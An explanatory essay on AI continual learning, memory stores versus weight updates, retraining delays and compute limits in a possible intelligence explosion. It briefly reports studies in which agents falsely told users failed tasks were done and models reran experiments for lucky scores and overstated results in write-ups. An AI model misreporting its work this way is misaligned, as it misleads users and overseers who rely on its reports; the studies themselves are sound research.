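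The system has to save a lesson somewhere to keep it after the session ends. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for passages related to the current question and copies the best matches into the context. Agents, which are models that can act through software tools, can also write to such a store, saving notes on what worked, written procedures known as skills, or programs to run again later.

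Notes, retrieval and long contexts can't overwrite what the model has learned, because they leave its weights unchanged. Deleting a bad note also undoes its effect completely. Storage is plentiful too. By the earlier estimates, a trillion-parameter model holds 250 to 450 gigabytes, less than an ordinary one-terabyte drive. But only text in the context can influence an answer, so the system is limited by what it can find and read at one time. Some designs also delete stored material to keep searches fast. *DYNA* (Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan, 2026), for example, connects a frozen model to a growing network of recorded events and removes events that are old or poorly connected.

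### How much does stored experience help?

The largest gains come from tasks that closely resemble each other. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document of notes that they could revise as they worked, without seeing the correct answers. GPT-4o used it on 100 puzzles where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers. Early on, the model wrote a Python program that tries every combination and saved it for later puzzles. It solved 99% of the puzzles, compared with 19% when it had the same instructions but the document was kept empty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%. Smaller models also gained little, partly because they filled their notes with flawed solutions.

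*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compared more than ten kinds of memory on sequences of tasks. The best method lets the agent reorganize its memory while it works. In four simulated environments with tasks such as household chores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 78% of the time with this method and 57% with a standard agent design that stores no procedures. On separate questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, the average score rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. Gains tended to be larger on datasets whose tasks were more similar to each other, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude.

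These tests gave the models familiar kinds of problems, so Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) designed *Continual Learning Bench* around information no model could have learned in pretraining. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with disguised table names and inconsistent price formats, and the names change halfway through. The researchers took the gap between a model's score without memory and the maximum score, and measured how much of it the model closed by using its experience. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context and no special memory software, closed 25.4% of the gap. The same model closed 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes. GPT-5.4 closed 20.1% with its full history and 8.6% with a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, which cost more than three times as much.

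*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of learning in context and in the weights. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B sequences of 21 to 44 tasks in each of four environments, using five task orders per environment. The model made 16 attempts at every task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them. One version kept transcripts of successful attempts in its context. Another used reinforcement learning to update a LoRA adapter after each round of attempts. A third did both.

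| Environment | Neither | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a code library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context gave a far larger gain than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence against the claim that a system must learn in its weights. However, the sequences were short, and reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts. On the database tasks, where the sequence was twice as long as the others, reinforcement learning did about as well as context.

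With stored transcripts alone, the model explored its surroundings less, but it also skipped useful checks. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any test queries. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, the model started testing its answers again and still avoided unnecessary exploration. So it learned facts about the environment from its context, while training the weights improved how it used them.

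### Does experience make AI researchers better?

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored experience helps agents with small machine-learning projects, which are closer to what a self-improving system would do. Five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use, typically with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files between problems, while the other started each problem fresh.

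A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Part of the early lead may reflect the scoring, which gave an agent zero until it submitted a working solution. The researchers also ran most comparisons only once. Still, an agent that reaches the same result sooner can run more projects, which would speed up a self-improvement loop even if experience never improved the final solutions.

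Experience can also narrow an agent's search. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), another study of AI research tasks, found cases where memory led an agent to stick with an earlier mistake, or with an approach when starting fresh would have produced a better one.

### When notes mislead or go unused

A stored lesson can become wrong when the world changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents use a simple calendar, task list and mail program, then changed one detail of how each tool worked without announcing it. For example, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". An agent that had used the old version often still wrote "attendees", and the calendar accepted the request but saved the event without participants.

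When the documentation was incomplete, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, agents with current experience 100%, and agents with outdated experience 23%. Outdated experience still caused most attempts to fail when the documentation was complete. In 347 of 348 such failures, the agent told the user it had done the task. The problem affected conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills, and it got worse with more experience. Checking the result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

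Other notes make little difference. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 attempts to fix real software bugs with three memory systems. With each system, the success rate was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without memory. An AI judge found that most retrieved notes were irrelevant and that agents ignored 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Retrieving more relevant notes would therefore solve only part of the problem.

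Stronger models may benefit less from stored guidance. In *REM* (2026), the same guidance raised the scores of three weaker coding models by 1 to 4 points but lowered those of the two strongest. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%, possibly because the guidance displaced reasoning that would have found the bug. *REM* ran most models only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

An agent's performance also depends on how it records its experience. In *Evo-Memory*, one simple retrieval method's success rate in a simulated laboratory fell from 46% to 27% when agents stored failed attempts alongside successful ones. But *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) improved a GPT-5.5 agent by turning successes and failures into separate kinds of notes. Over sequences of 200 tasks, using both kinds together worked best.

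Catastrophic forgetting can happen even when a model learns through notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods of teaching Qwen3-8B to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions instead of changing its weights. This greatly improved its answers about finance, but almost all of the improvement disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which changes the weights, was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels. But when the model learned facts that had changed on Wikipedia, self-distillation damaged its knowledge of unchanged facts more than rewriting the instructions did.

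Keeping separate notes for different kinds of work can prevent some of this interference. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that separate notes raised the average score on a series of code-repair tasks by 0.063 compared with one shared store. The shared store did slightly worse than never updating the memory. As with separate LoRA adapters, though, the system has to recognize which notes apply.

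### The limits of long contexts

A system could avoid retrieval errors by keeping everything in its context. Several companies offer context windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, according to Transformer. A system that used 30,000 tokens a day could fit 67 days of work in 2 million tokens and 500 days in 15 million, although an agent that writes long chains of reasoning would fill the space much faster. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have been growing 30-fold per year.

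The usable length of a context window may be much shorter than its full length. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) cites evidence that models with 128,000-token windows stop benefiting from added context after about 20,000 tokens. Epoch AI reports that leading models are getting much better at using long contexts, so this limit may not last.

Long contexts also take a lot of computation. In a standard transformer, every token can draw on every earlier one, so a context of $n$ tokens involves about $n^2/2$ pairs. Making the context ten times longer creates about 100 times as many pairs. A model also has to process its notes each time it uses them, while a lesson in the weights adds no text to read. If training the lesson into the weights takes $F$ units of computation and reading the note takes $c$ per use, training requires less computation overall after $F/c$ uses.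 A developer running thousands of copies of an AI researcher would reach that point quickly, though software that saves and reuses the processed notes can lower $c$.

Models also have little training data that shows people learning from long experience. The long texts available for pretraining are mostly books, reports and collections of code, and few record someone doing a job for months, making mistakes, getting feedback and gradually improving. A model trained on such texts may be good at finding a fact in a million tokens but poor at changing its approach because of something that went wrong 500,000 tokens earlier.

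Developers could collect records of agents at work, or use reinforcement learning on tasks where success depends on earlier experience. But each practice attempt would take a long time, and Epoch AI warns that longer training runs slow down research. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could work much like learning on the job. The post includes a training method for this, which it describes as an untested sketch.

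### Can notes hold a skill?

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a reply to Dwarkesh Patel, Nathan Lambert argues that the kind of continual learning Patel describes doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Lambert predicts that scaling will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks that language models could transform the world without that kind of learning.

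Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI companies pay for specialized training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models could soon learn on the job as people do, there would be little reason to train them in each of these skills beforehand. But companies might still do so because training a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it, so their spending doesn't prove that on-the-job learning is far off.

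A deeper objection is that some knowledge is hard to write down. An NVIDIA blog post gives the example of a first machine learning lecture, which can leave a person with useful intuitions years after they have forgotten the words. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that a frozen model can use its context to choose among ideas it can already represent, but that truly new ideas lie far outside that range, however long the context is.

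Several experiments fit this view without proving it. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) concludes that a model shown its past attempts and their scores mostly imitates the examples and does little that resembles reinforcement learning. In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026), giving a Qwen model memories of its earlier reasoning lowered its score on one mathematics contest from 50% to 40%, though it raised the score on another from 10% to 16.7%. In the database tasks studied by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the original model often ran test queries before it submitted an answer. It did so less when it relied on transcripts, and largely recovered the habit with reinforcement learning.

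GPT-4o, however, stored its puzzle solver as text, and the solver was a general method that worked on new puzzles. Even *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, which argues that lasting expertise has to end up in the weights, accepts that written rules and programs can generalize perfectly. This matters for AI research because a better training algorithm is itself a program.

Some methods fall between notes and ordinary training. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) points out that a single worked example of complex reasoning can exceed 10,000 tokens, so few fit in a context. Its method trains a compact set of numbers, called a prefix, that the model reads before each problem. The model's own weights stay frozen, so training the prefix doesn't overwrite them. But a model can't write a prefix the way it writes a note, because a prefix has to be trained.

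A better test would start with a skill that a model lacks and that reinforcement learning reliably teaches, such as choosing strong moves in an unfamiliar board game without time to calculate. One copy would train its weights on practice games. A frozen copy would get the same games, feedback and computing power, and could write any notes or programs. Both would then play new positions under the same time limit. If the frozen copy remained much weaker even after far more practice and with notes written by the trained copy, that would be good evidence that the skill has to be in the weights. If it caught up, the critics would need to find a different skill that notes can't teach.

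## How much would training each new model from scratch slow takeoff?

Some skills may have to be stored in weights, but a developer can train them into a new model instead of the one that discovered them. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore reply that no model needs to learn without forgetting, as long as each one can help train a better successor.

A successor trained from scratch has no old knowledge to lose, and developers can make its network larger if the last one was too small. It can also benefit from discoveries that earlier models recorded, such as a better training algorithm, without sharing any of their weights.

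Anything a model learned but nobody recorded is lost when its successor is trained from scratch. For example, an AI researcher that had developed good judgment about which experiments to run would need to pass it on through notes or training examples. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measurable properties that determine whether progress feeds on itself, including how well improvements carry over to successors and how long the development cycle is. The length of the cycle matters here because every successor requires a new training run.

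### How much AI research does AI do?

AI developers already use their current models to help build the next ones, but people are still heavily involved.

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the increase may be due to changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda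 humana* (2026).

People still supply most of the main ideas. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training (the stages after pretraining) and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

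It is less clear how much this help speeds up overall progress. OpenAI's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap is only weak evidence of acceleration. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company's pretraining improved much faster in 2026. But OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027*.

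Google's evidence is mixed too. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on that model, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes. The same article reports that an internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so these figures are consistent with either a modest acceleration or none.

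The following month, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief as Gemini narrows gap with rivals* (2026). The October measurements are stronger evidence than an executive's interview remarks, but they don't cover the latest models.

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method, the kind of discovery that one model could pass to its successor (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours each, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of a graphics chip. They compared the results with a method invented by humans that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

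Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous count. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance, and they overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models had probably seen the human method during training but still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

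This was only one invention, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar difficulties. Agents wrote papers on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally studied them rejected both papers. If people have to check every result for exaggeration, their time will limit the pace of research no matter how many agents a lab runs.

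### Why five doublings become six

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow progress if AI eventually did all of this research without people. Forethought, which published it, describes it as a rough research note.

Davidson measures acceleration by $N$, the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. The pace here is the number of efficiency doublings per year. A low $N$ means rapid acceleration. Davidson's central estimate is about 5, but $N$ could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

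The value of $N$ depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of the total research done so far doubles software efficiency $r$ times, and that the output of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency. Then, for $r$ above 1,

$$N = \frac{r}{r-1}$$

If $r$ is 1.25, software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles, compared with only twice if $r$ is 2. At $r = 1$, research gets harder just fast enough to cancel the benefit of better AI researchers, so the pace stays constant. Below 1, progress slows.

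This calculation assumes that better software takes effect immediately. If every improvement requires a new training run, the development cycle consists of research and training. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a developer has to make both twice as fast.

Five doublings of software efficiency would make the research twice as fast. A sixth could halve training time on the same number of chips, if the developer uses it to train an equally capable model with half the compute instead of a more capable model with the same compute. The whole cycle would then be twice as fast after six doublings instead of five.

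In general, retraining changes $N$ to $N+1$, so acceleration takes 20% longer if $N$ is 5 and twice as long if $N$ is 1. The slowdown is therefore largest in the scenarios that would otherwise be the most explosive.

Under these assumptions, retraining can't stop the acceleration. This is easy to see with the measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, in which a loop accelerates on its own if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the amount of efficiency gained each month by more than 1%. For a given $N$, the increase is

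$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right)\%$$

This is 1.2% for $N = 5$ and about 1.17% for $N = 6$. Adding one to $N$ always leaves it above 1%.

But the loop must be strong enough to accelerate at all. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts today's AI below the 1% threshold, while Davidson's estimate of five doublings applies to AI that has fully automated AI research.

### From 5 months to 16

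Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models, which show much longer delays. They start when AI has just automated AI research and software progress is about ten times faster than in 2025, and they calculate how long capabilities would take to become infinite. Real systems would reach some limit first, but the time to infinity is a convenient way to compare scenarios.

Without retraining, the answer follows from a short calculation. Let $T$ be the time the first doubling takes. The pace doubles every $N$ doublings, so after $x$ doublings the time per doubling has fallen to $T \times 2^{-x/N}$. The total time is

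$$\int_0^\infty T \times 2^{-x/N}\,dx = \frac{T N}{\ln 2}$$

The total is finite because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If $N$ is 3 and the first doubling takes 1.2 months, the formula gives 5.2 months, close to the spreadsheet's 5.

The early doublings take most of this time. With $N = 3$, the first ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient and take 90% of the total time. The time to infinity is therefore also a reasonable estimate of the time to a very large but finite improvement.

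The spreadsheets give the following results, with all times in months:

| $N$ | First doubling | Formula, no retraining | Spreadsheet, no retraining | With an initial 100-day run | With an initial 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Training each new model from scratch makes takeoff last more than three times as long if the first AI to automate AI research took 100 days to train, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it took 30 days. With 100-day runs, takeoff lasts less than 10 months only in the most extreme case. Retraining could therefore extend a takeoff of a few months to a year or more, without preventing it.

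In the model with retraining, half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training. The AI's productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms make little difference at first because they improve only new training, and most of the total still comes from the original 100-day run.

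The table in Davidson's research note shows the total in the worked example growing to 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days. The note's text doesn't match the table, giving increases of more than 3 times after 100 days and 100 times after 200.

The spreadsheet doesn't really model training from scratch, because its running total keeps counting the original run, as if developers were continuing to train the same model and it forgot nothing. After 60 days, new training contributes only 0.6 of the 1.6 total, so a model trained from scratch with that compute would be less capable than the one it was supposed to replace. After 200 days, new training contributes 12 of 13, so counting the original run makes little difference. Starting from scratch would therefore add to the delay mainly in the early months. Forethought mentions another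 version of the model, by Ege Erdil, that does require new models to start from scratch.

The comparison may also understate the delay because both models start with the same software doubling time, 35 days when $N$ is 3. Davidson describes the model without retraining as using all its compute for research and the model with retraining as using half, so research should start twice as fast in the model without retraining. If it did, the explosion in that model would take about 2.5 months instead of 5, and retraining would make the explosion last more than six times as long.

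The spreadsheets give longer delays than the 20% estimate because they are based on a different assumption about when training runs get shorter. In the main spreadsheet, AI suddenly makes research ten times faster while a training run still takes 100 days. In the 20% estimate, research speeds up gradually and developers shorten their runs along the way, so training is already much quicker by the time research is ten times faster.

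OpenAI's figures fit gradual automation better, since its agents are improving over months and are much better at some research tasks than others. But gradual automation leads to short training runs only if developers choose to shorten them, and they can instead use the efficiency gains to train more capable models. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind described the pretraining run for Gemini 4 as the company's largest and most ambitious so far, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. If developers keep choosing more capable models over shorter runs, they could reach full automation with runs that still take months.

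### Can developers shorten or skip the training run?

Using less compute shortens a training run only if the remaining work can be spread efficiently across the chips. Training consists of many steps, and each step depends on the weights from the one before. If a better algorithm needs half as many steps, the run takes half as long on the same chips. But if the algorithm needs the same number of steps and halves the computation in each, the chips have less work to share and may spend so much time exchanging results that the run gets only slightly faster.

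More chips help for the same reason and up to the same limit. Davidson's estimate assumes that developers can spread training widely enough. He acknowledges that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more.

Ord's analysis implies that a minimum length for training runs would prevent the infinite growth in the spreadsheets but would still allow rapid progress. With a minimum of 10 days, a lab that trained one model after another could produce about 36 generations a year, and the improvement from each generation to the next could keep getting larger.

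AI has already made training slightly faster. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one of the matrix calculations used to train Gemini by 23%. Playtech reports that this cut total training time by about 1%. It would take about 69 such improvements to halve the length of a run. Larger savings would probably have to come from changes to the training method itself.

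Developers can also do research while a model is training. Davidson's simple estimate assumes that research and training happen one after the other, so it may overstate the delay. But an older model has to do the research during the run, and many of its discoveries will come too late to include in the new model.

Some improvements don't need a new pretraining run. Davidson's analysis leaves out more efficient ways of running a model and improvements made after pretraining, but he notes that these could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. Better tools and instructions can take effect immediately, and fine-tuning usually takes less time than pretraining.

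OpenAI's recent history suggests that such improvements can be large. Pachocki published figures on how well the company's base models predict text, which measures progress in pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

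The comparison is imperfect because the models split text into tokens differently and OpenAI had little unseen text to test them on. Toby Ord also suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artifact of measurement. Similar scores don't mean that OpenAI reused the same base model. Still, the figures suggest that abilities can improve a lot while the quality of pretraining hardly changes.

Post-training brings back the problem of forgetting because it changes the weights of an existing model. Developers can limit forgetting by starting each new version from the same saved base model and training it on all the post-training data together. This takes less compute than starting from random weights, but new skills still have to fit into a network of fixed size.

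Pachocki suggests that AI research could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, Free Press Journal reports. Small experiments could test these advances quickly, but a developer would have to pretrain a new model to benefit fully from them, because post-training can't make use of a better pretraining method.

### Training competes with experiments for chips

Retraining also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. How much this slows research depends on how well AI researchers can make up for the lost compute, for example by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully.

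Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this trade-off with a standard economic formula. Research compute $K$ and labor $L$, which can come from people or AI, combine to produce research effort $F$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the relative weight of compute and labor, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute limits research effort no matter how much labor there is.

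To see the difference, give compute and labor equal weight and start with one unit of each, which produces one unit of research effort. Then increase labor to 100 units:

| | $\sigma = 2$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort with 1 unit of compute | 30.3 | 1.98 |
| Research effort with half a unit of compute | 28.7 | 0.995 |

When $\sigma$ is 2, giving half the compute to training reduces research effort by only about 5%. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, it reduces research effort by half, and 100 times as much labor with half the original compute produces slightly less research effort than the lab had at the start.

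Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. If the fall in relative price caused this increase, compute can probably replace labor fairly easily. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

But research also needs more compute as AI models grow, because some experiments have to be close in size to the best current models. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version in which researchers need a certain number of these near-frontier experiments rather than a certain amount of raw compute. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

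The two estimates imply very different conditions for an intelligence explosion. If $\sigma$ is above 1, a software-only explosion is possible as long as AI researchers improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find that even a constant number of human researchers could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

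The data are too limited to show which estimate is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The researchers had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. The first estimate is also doubtful, because if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of frontier training runs should not have changed the result.

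In the second version, the number of experiments a lab can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute needed for a frontier run. Training ever larger successors therefore leaves the lab with fewer experiments. If it used efficiency gains to make frontier runs smaller instead, it could run more experiments as well as shorten the wait.

AI could also ease the compute constraint by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict the result of a full-size run from one that uses a thousandth of the compute, they can run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume, in their conditions for an intelligence explosion, that AI is no better than people at making such predictions. If AI kept getting better at them, compute would be less of a constraint.

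OpenAI reports that its researchers said they would trade a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their best coding agents for three months. This suggests that agents can currently make up for a moderate loss of compute. But the question was hypothetical, and the answer might be very different for a lab that already had 100 times as much AI labor. OpenAI said in its September report that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

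Cunningham and colleagues consider these bottlenecks together. In their framework, even AI that can do all AI research doesn't necessarily cause self-sustaining acceleration, because the feedback may still be too weak.

In a note for METR summarizing the paper's conclusions, two of its authors write that acceleration could fizzle out because of shortages of data, of compute for training or running models, or of experiments. They add that it could also fizzle out if gains in AI research ability don't extend to other abilities, or if new algorithms improve only some capabilities. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part of their model is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable.

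Computing power need not stay fixed either. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one area of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough to the remaining tasks. Six years is much longer than the 5 to 16 months in the software-only spreadsheets with $N = 3$, but here software progress doesn't have to make up for a shortage of chips by itself.

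## Would solving continual learning make takeoff faster?

In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' economic model, explosive growth depends on how quickly automation spreads from software research to other work. Continual learning could speed up that spread, because an AI model could learn each new kind of work by doing it. It could also shorten the wait for better AI models, if developers could keep improving one instead of training a successor.

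### One model in every job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Human employees become useful by building up context, examining their failures and finding small improvements, whereas a language model starts every session with the same abilities. Patel compares giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away, and writing notes for the next student. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, existing models would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

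The same essay explains why progress could be sudden once models can learn on the job. Each person has to learn a trade separately, but copies of a model start with identical weights, so a developer might be able to combine what they all learn. A million copies working for a day would together gain about 2,700 years of experience. One model would in effect learn every job in the economy, and Patel thinks it might quickly become superintelligent without any further progress in algorithms. This "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" would not require AI to do AI research.

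Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. He expected companies to release weak versions of continual learning first, which would give the world some warning.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, instead describes continual training inside an AI company. The company trains its model, Agent-2, indefinitely, updating the weights each day with data that the previous day's version generated, including attempts at difficult tasks. Copies of Agent-2 also do AI research, so the company can benefit from new training data without waiting for another pretraining run.

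Such a process would need hundreds of updates to build on each other without serious forgetting. Xu and colleagues ran their self-training loop for three rounds, and Zhang and Li ran theirs for five, so these studies provide little evidence about whether this would work.

### What 2026 delivered

Some people at Anthropic expected the problem to be easier than Patel did. In August 2025, Dario Amodei called continual learning "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reports. Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

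The best argument for their optimism is that long contexts might make weight updates unnecessary, as Amodei has suggested. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a later essay by Patel, explains this argument before questioning it. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive, and a large enough context window could hold that much experience. Training is far less efficient than human learning, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

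By early December 2026, the public evidence fell short of Douglas's prediction. Researchers had used self-distillation and Sleep to teach only two or three things in sequence, to research models with at most 8 billion parameters. In late November, Patel still wrote that current models lacked basic learning abilities (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He said GPT-6 could solve famous mathematics problems but couldn't be his video editor.

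Whether researchers have "solved" continual learning also depends on what they want it to do. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, distinguishes shallow continual learning from a much stronger form. In his account, pretraining gives a model shallow abilities across many subjects, while reinforcement learning gives it deep, creative ability in skills developers have chosen by hand. Shallow continual learning would adapt a copy of the model to a particular workplace. That could make AI much more valuable and displace many workers, but the copy wouldn't gain deep ability in new skills. For that, the AI would have to set up its own reinforcement learning whenever it lacked a skill.

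Nesov therefore doesn't expect shallow continual learning to bring forward human-level AI in 2026–2028. Another commenter objected that it could still greatly increase the length of the tasks AI can do. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, experience made agents faster but barely improved their final results, which gives some support to both sides.

In *The next big breakthrough*, Patel describes "dreaming" as a possible route to the stronger form. A model would build simulations of its work and practice in them. EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, similarly plays dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. Patel's proposal goes further than the dreaming stage in Sleep, where the model writes practice text. Patel considers the idea speculative because an economy is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

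### Combining what the copies learn

The rapid explosion Patel describes depends on getting the lessons of many copies into one model, and long contexts don't make this easy. According to *The next big breakthrough*, Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. A million tokens of one copy's experience would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's 16-bit weights. No model could read a million such records at once, so the lessons would have to be compressed, either into notes or into the weights through training.

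One approach is to let each copy update its own weights and then merge the results. This can go wrong even in the model with two weights. Suppose two copies of it start with the weights (0, 0). The first learns to output 1 for the input (1, 0), which changes its weights to (1, 0). The second learns to output 4 for the input (1, 1), which changes its weights to (2, 2).

| Method | Weights | Output for (1, 0), target 1 | Output for (1, 1), target 4 |
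|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two updates | (3, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Average the two updates | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
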